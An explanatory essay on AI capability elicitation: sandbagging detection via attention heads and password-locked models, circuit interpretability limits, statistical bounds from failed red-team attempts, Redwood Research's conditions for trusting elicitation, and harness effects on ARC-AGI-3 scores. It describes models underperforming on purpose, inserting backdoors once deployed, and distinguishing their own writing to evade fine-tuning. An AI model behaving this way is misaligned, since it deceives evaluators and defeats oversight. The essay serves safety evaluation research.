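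They tested this on three models, with locks created by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A change at a single layer restored most of the performance in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The layer where the model wrote the record most strongly was a good predictor of where the change would work best. The account also explains some of the failures, including those on circuit-broken models, whose layers write the record and produce the answer in the same step. Tan and colleagues did unlock these models by replaying the stored results of reading the password, but they prove that this gives the same answers as putting the password in the prompt.

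Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a broader sign of sandbagging in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They gave 400 questions to four models with 20 to 70 billion weights, telling them once to answer correctly and once to underperform. They linked heads whose activations varied together and sorted the heads into groups. When told to underperform, every model had fewer links within groups with every grouping method. The drop was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, while rewording the instruction to answer correctly changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

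Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. It lowered accuracy under the honest instruction by at most 1.25 points. Combined with five worked examples, it raised the largest model's score on one test from 20% to 47%. On the models trained to underperform, it added less than 1.5 points to what prompting achieved. Niyigaba and colleagues say they haven't established a causal relationship between the links and sandbagging. Their intervention changed the heads, so it could have worked even if the missing links were only a side effect.

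### Many explanations for one network

An intervention can restore an ability even if nobody knows how the model exercises it. To learn how, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single circuit.

Researchers trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or by checking for either "A without B" or "B without A". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they could interpret each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543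 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

The number of such explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, and no network that Méloux and colleagues trained had only one. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once. They couldn't search a large model this way, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network for recognising handwritten digits. They accept that language models might be different, but think anyone who believes this should explain why.

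Here there are conflicting explanations of what one network, with one set of weights, is doing, which is a different problem from the possibility that Martians reason by another mechanism. The conflict is harmless for claims about outputs, because every explanation predicts the same answers. It is more serious for the mechanism view, since a researcher might find one explanation on which the network uses the right process and another on which it doesn't.

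Better tests might rule out many of these explanations. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be the one that does it when the whole network runs, just as a backup generator can power a hospital but normally doesn't. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it omits.

A related problem affects tests of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, change one variable, translate the result back and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They usually allow only linear translations, which mix the activations by weighted sums. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof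 relies on a few assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input.

In experiments, the researchers even matched an algorithm to networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, even on sentences the researchers had not used to fit the translation. The translation itself was computing the answer, much as an overly powerful probe does.

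Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. Restricting the test to linear translations therefore makes it informative. But the restriction is justified only if models store the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't.

### Checking internal evidence without behaviour

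Friedman and Duede argue that interpretability has to start from behaviour, but some claims about internals seem to need less than that. Villuri and colleagues had constructed the conclusions themselves and knew which were valid, so they could check their probe without relying on the model's "yes" answers, which were useless. This established that the activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. To establish that the model could act on the difference, they had to correct the threshold and look at the resulting answers.

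Claims that a model uses some information always depend on outputs, because a change in the output shows that an intervention worked. But the outputs need not be the ones in dispute. An evaluator could validate a method on models whose abilities she knows and then apply it to one whose abilities she doesn't.

How well this works depends on how similar the cases are. Le and colleagues also used their direction to detect sandbagging. Detection remained almost perfect when they moved from school science to hazardous subjects, but its score was 0.42, where 0.5 is chance, when they moved from one cause of sandbagging to another. Similarly, the probes in the sandbagging audit were useful on one model but gave false alarms on others that had an odd stylistic habit. An auditor who doesn't know why a model might be underperforming can't tell which result to expect.

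### Could inspection show that an ability is absent?

Villuri and colleagues treat knowledge as absent when neither a probe nor the output scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested this with a task in which an ant makes several moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 70% of the time for paths of two or three moves, but only 58% of the time for four to six moves, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

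The paper's abstract calls such cases "undetected", which is more accurate. The probe can find only what a weighted sum can pick out at one layer, and the model might hold the information in another form. The test also covers only what the model works out before it starts to write. On the logic task, letting the small model write out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 50% to 90%. Correcting the threshold raised it only to 81%. Each token gives the model another round of computation, so a probe that finds nothing at the start can't show that the model won't reach the answer later.

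A failed intervention doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, either. Reference-grafting recovered nothing from circuit-broken models that still performed well when given their passwords. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised. Nobody would find the difference without a magnet. Similarly, an ability that today's methods don't reveal may still be there.

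These are limits of present tools. In principle, the weights could show that an ability is absent, because they determine how the model responds to every input. For example, the claim that no prompt gives a model more than a 1% chance of writing a certain passage is either true or false, and if it is true, a mathematical proof could establish it without anyone running every prompt. Programmers sometimes use such proofs to show that a program will never reach a dangerous state.

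Very crude proofs that a model lacks a capability are already possible. A model with 2 gigabytes of weights almost certainly can't recite a random 10-gigabyte file created independently of it, just as a model is too small to hold a table of every 12-digit sum. But this argument works only for material that can't be compressed. It can't rule out that a model can plan a cyberattack, which may take a few general methods that fit into far less space. A proof about cyberattacks would also need an exact definition of which outputs count as a workable plan.

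Even much better tools might face limits. Someone could build a model that contains an encrypted recipe and a circuit that decrypts it when the prompt supplies the key. An inspector might notice the circuit, but if the encryption is sound, she could not feasibly tell the encrypted recipe from random numbers. The weights would still determine whether the model can produce the recipe. Ordinary training is unlikely to result in such a model, but Méloux and colleagues cite work suggesting that some questions about a network's circuits may take too much computation to answer in any case.

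Inspecting a model's internals cannot settle whether something the model does only when its activations are altered counts as one of its capabilities. If an analysis proved that no prompt makes a model write malware but that a small change to one layer's activations does, people could accept the proof and still disagree about whether the model can write malware.

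## What a successful or failed elicitation attempt shows

Nobody can yet prove from a large model's weights that no prompt will make it write malware, so evaluators have to rely on elicitation attempts. Suppose a team asks a model for a working exploit 300 times. If the model writes one, and the request didn't give the method away, the team knows that the model can write one. If it fails every time, the team knows only that it did not get an exploit with the elicitation budget it allowed (the prompts, examples, computing power, tools and time).

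On the dispositional view, one success under suitable conditions proves that a model can write an exploit. A failed attempt does not prove that it cannot, because that claim covers all suitable conditions, including those nobody has tried.

### What a success shows

A successful elicitation attempt is evidence of a capability only if the prompt does not contain the answer and no tool does the work credited to the model. The model could also succeed by luck, but this is mainly a concern for short answers, such as a choice from four options.

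A single success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. If one attempt in 300 works, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate that low is a concern for someone worried about attacks, because an attacker may need only one working exploit, but it is far too low for a company that wants the model to find most of the flaws in its own software. A few dozen failures can refute a claim that the model does something reliably, while one success cannot establish it.

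If the model succeeds only after fine-tuning, this shows that the tuned model has the capability. The less the training added, the stronger the evidence that the original model had it too. Excess description length is one way to measure how much the training added.

How much a success shows also depends on how broad the claim is. A model that continues the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with 21 can continue that sequence, but it may not be good at reasoning. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to other things. Psychologists expect a good reasoner to do well on syllogisms and planning problems as well as sequences, and to have a good working memory. A benchmark with one kind of task tests few of these relations. Yet people who hear that a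 model can reason tend to expect the related abilities too, as they would of a person. Freiesleben accepts that these relations may turn out differently in language models, so evaluators have to test them rather than assume they carry over from psychology.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose the 300 attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success. The chance that they all fail is

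(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true success rate p is 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 4.9%, and if p is higher, the chance is lower. This is what it means to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

A success rate just under 1% may still be dangerous. If users make a million such requests, the model could write nearly 10,000 exploits.

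The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the team chose only ten programs as targets and tried each 30 times. If the model either can break a given program or can't, repeating the attempt adds almost no information, and the team has only ten independent results. Ten failures are consistent with a model that can break a quarter of all such programs.

Even with 300 different targets, the bound applies to an average over inputs drawn the same way as the tests. It allows one prompt in a hundred to work every time, and an attacker would look for that prompt and keep using it. It also doesn't cover inputs the team's method could never have produced, such as an unknown password, or requests in Korean when all the tests were in English.

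Good red teams read each failure and write a better prompt, rather than drawing prompts at random. This makes them much more likely to find a success if there is one, but the formula doesn't apply to their attempts, because the probability of success changes as the team learns. A team that also wants a statistical bound can search first, settle on the best set-up it has found, and then run that set-up on new targets.

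### From "did not" to "cannot"

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* analyses what else evaluators need before a failed elicitation attempt supports a claim about safety. For practical purposes, it defines a capability as an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) a coding model inserts into a company's software each month. Evaluators construct a similar task, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate from the result to the deployment.

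On this definition, the same model could have a high capability in one deployment and a low one in another. A skill that nobody in a given deployment could bring out would not count there. This suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a bound for that release doesn't cover what a thief could do with the weights, because the thief's use is another deployment and needs its own bound.

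A deployment can turn out worse than the test because people get more out of the model than the evaluators did. To rule this out, Redwood Research compares the labour and skill on each side. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists who might use the model, but it can't match everyone who might work on a model with public weights. Better prompting or fine-tuning methods may also appear after the test. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the evaluation from time to time and respond if the result gets worse, but once the weights are public, it can't take the model back.

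A model can also behave worse in deployment than in testing because some input triggers behaviour that the tests did not, even if no user is trying to elicit it. A sandbagging model might perform poorly in an evaluation and then insert backdoors when deployed in a company. A larger red team doesn't solve this problem. Evaluators need reasons to believe that their method would have overcome the underperformance, and those reasons depend on the method.

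### When a failed prompt is good evidence

The method that requires fewer resources is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to help with any request, including harmful ones. Redwood Research sets out an argument for trusting the result. The evaluators list the ways the model might underperform, argue that helpful-only training removed most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely.

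A model's aversion to harmful tasks should be easy to remove, because it would also show up in training if the developer included some dangerous tasks. Other causes of underperformance are less obvious. A model asked to fool a probe on its activations might write what a person would write in reply, without working out how to fool the probe. A model that sandbags deliberately could underperform only on the few tasks that matter most, so training would rarely affect the behaviour.

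Evaluators can look for signs of such targeted sandbagging by checking whether the model can come up with the strategy, whether its score falls below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving harder ones. Redwood Research judged that models at the time could barely reason about sandbagging, but that judgement does not carry over to newer models and gets harder to defend as they improve.

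The other two checks work only if evaluators know roughly how well the model should do. Nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own activations, so a low score there would not look suspicious. Where performance is easier to predict, a model that sandbags on a few tasks will have low scores that stand out. If it sandbags on many, engineers trying to improve the model will probably train it to stop underperforming.

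### When a failure after fine-tuning is good evidence

Evaluators who can't rule out sandbagging can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test it on fresh examples. In the sandbagging audit, one correct demonstration restored both models' performance. But failure after fine-tuning is evidence of inability only if the model would also have underperformed on the training examples, the training penalised this, and the penalty was strong enough to change its behaviour.

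A model may sandbag on test tasks without underperforming in training. Redwood Research imagines a developer who collects ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags only on the task of colluding with other models, there is an even chance that that task ends up in the test set, and training then never addresses the sandbagging. Random assignment works well with thousands of varied tasks but not with ten.

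A model may also be able to distinguish its own writing from someone else's. It could then imitate the demonstrations during training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Developers can make this harder by switching irregularly between human and model text within a demonstration, or they can use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it wrote itself.

Training may also fail to penalise underperformance because the demonstrations are worse than what the model can do. This happened when Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a weaker model's answers. Human experts can cause the same problem if the model's best strategy differs from theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their scores about eight times as often as people do, so training them to work like people might make them worse. Rewarding good answers instead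 of demonstrating them helps only if the graders can recognise a good answer.

Training may fail to elicit a capability even if it correctly penalises underperformance. If the model underperforms on one training task in a thousand, correcting it hardly changes the average loss, so the training may leave the habit in place. In reinforcement learning, a model might avoid trying its best strategies, so the training never rewards them. Evaluators can often fix this by telling the model which strategy to try, but they have to think of it first. Training runs may also be unable to exercise some skills, such as learning from a month of continuous work.

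Redwood Research thinks the strongest assurance comes from trying the elicitation method on models with known hidden abilities, as researchers have done with password-locked models. If the method recovers many abilities that were hidden in different ways, evaluators have some reason to expect it to recover other hidden abilities. But researchers can run this check only on abilities they already know how to bring out.

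### From tested tasks to untested ones

Even if the evaluators have good reason to think that the model did its best, they still have to infer how it would perform on the tasks they are worried about from how it performed on the tasks they set. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose every emerald examined before a certain time was green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue". An emerald is grue if it was examined before that time and is green, or if it was not examined before that time and is blue. The first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

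Reynolds (2026) applies this to benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A model that does well on a legal test may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text it is given, or at recognising questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit its answers, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and comparing current cases. A thousand more questions of the same type would not show which is right.

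Failed attempts can also fit more than one claim about what a model can't do. If a model fails in three hundred attempts to write exploits, all for C programs, the results fit both the claim that it can't write exploits and the narrower claim that it can't write them for C programs. They give no reason to prefer the broader claim.

Goodman's own answer was to prefer terms with a good record in past predictions, which is why we should prefer "green" to "grue". This is of limited help with language models, because "reasoning" has only a short record with machines, despite its long record with people. Reynolds instead recommends testing some cases of the kind the claim is about, varying the features most likely to make a difference, using background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeating the study on new systems and at new sites. Evaluators usually can't test dangerous tasks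 directly, so they depend on the other three methods, as they do when they extrapolate from harmless tasks.

A capability claim often depends on several such steps, and Reynolds's main point is that good evidence for each step separately doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Suppose one study finds errors in 10% of a model's legal memos, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of errors that researchers planted in memos. If lawyers catch the model's own errors at the same rate, 1% of memos will reach clients with an error. If the model's errors are harder to spot and lawyers catch only 40% of them, the figure is 6%, although both studies were sound. In a real case that Reynolds cites, companies advertised AI tools for legal research as free of invented content because the tools looked up real documents, but Magesh and colleagues (2025) found such content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

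### One set of weights, very different scores

One benchmark result shows how much a score can depend on elicitation. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games that come without rules or stated goals. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the model solved 70% of the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the model achieved this with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% with the standard one.

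ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the previous version, explains the difference between the two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

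OpenAI had already investigated the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

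Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on the same public games, reaching 95.35%. Part of the gain may come from retries, since the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

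| Model and games | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Reasoning kept, long conversations condensed | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort | 99.9% |

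The model could score at least 57 percentage points higher than 38.3%, and showing this required no change to its weights. An evaluator who had reached 38.3% might well have thought it was the model's limit, since she had already tripled its score.

Spending more doesn't necessarily elicit more. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 on the standard harness at medium reasoning effort, but 99.9% for $18,817 with Provider Adapter at high effort. On the standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), though this may partly be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. All the reported costs for GPT-6 Astra also exceed the limit of $10,000 a run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Readers therefore can't conclude much from the amount spent, or from a stated spending limit, unless the report also describes the set-up.

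The set-up can change which model scores higher. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. On ARC Prize's main list, which gives one score for each model, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

On the record view, GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores are both correct, each for its own protocol, as are the two evaluators' conflicting results on the hacking tasks. This view fits ARC Prize's practice of labelling each result with its harness, but again it gives no reason to treat the lower score as an underestimate.

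On the dispositional view, the model has one input-output profile, and the two harnesses send it different inputs. With Provider Adapter, those inputs include the model's own earlier reasoning. The harness therefore adds no outside knowledge of the game, and the 100% result shows that the model can play these games when it has access to that reasoning. Schema is a harder case because it also gives the model a method. Providing a method seems fair when testing what a skilled developer could get out of GPT-5.6 Sol, but less fair when testing whether the model would come up with the method itself.

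A defender of the mechanism view would want to know how the model wins, which the score alone can't show, whichever harness it comes from. ARC Prize found a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves in GPT-6 Astra's notes, which suggests that the model builds a working description of each game. But the notes are outputs, and they may not match the computation that selects the model's moves.

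### What the rules require

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models for serious risks. Their elicitation must at least match the methods that relevant malicious users could apply and the tools with which people are expected to use the model. They must also reduce the risk that sandbagging distorts the results, provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and describe how they elicited the model's capabilities. The Code doesn't specify how much computing power or how many attempts would be enough.

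Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, evaluations were likewise meant to approximate the most that a relevant attacker could extract, with the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was similarly whether researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could get useful results. Both correspond to Redwood Research's comparison between a red team and the people it stands in for. Unlike a fixed budget, such a standard can keep up as methods improve. But outsiders can judge whether a company has met it only if the company says what its evaluators tried.

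If a model suspects it is being tested, it may behave differently from how it would in use, and more trials under the same recognisable conditions won't reveal the difference. Outside assessors may also have limited access. ARC Prize, for example, could preserve GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning between requests but could not read it.

### Two capability statements

A useful capability statement names the model, the task and the conditions. For a positive result, this can be short:

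GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in a single run at high reasoning effort, using a harness that preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The run cost $18,817. The model's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%.

A negative statement needs more detail, because the reader has to judge what the evaluators might have missed. For an imaginary model, it could read:

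> Five evaluators spent 400 hours trying to get this model to write working exploits for web servers written in C. They used a copy trained not to refuse, gave it a debugger and worked examples, and fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. They then ran their best set-up once on each of 300 servers, drawn at random from a list of servers with known flaws, and it produced no working exploits. With 95% confidence, this set-up would succeed on fewer than 1% of servers drawn from the same list. The same procedure recovered most of the hidden ability in two of three password-locked models. The evaluators did not test other kinds of software. They will repeat the test when better tools or fine-tuning methods become available to likely attackers.
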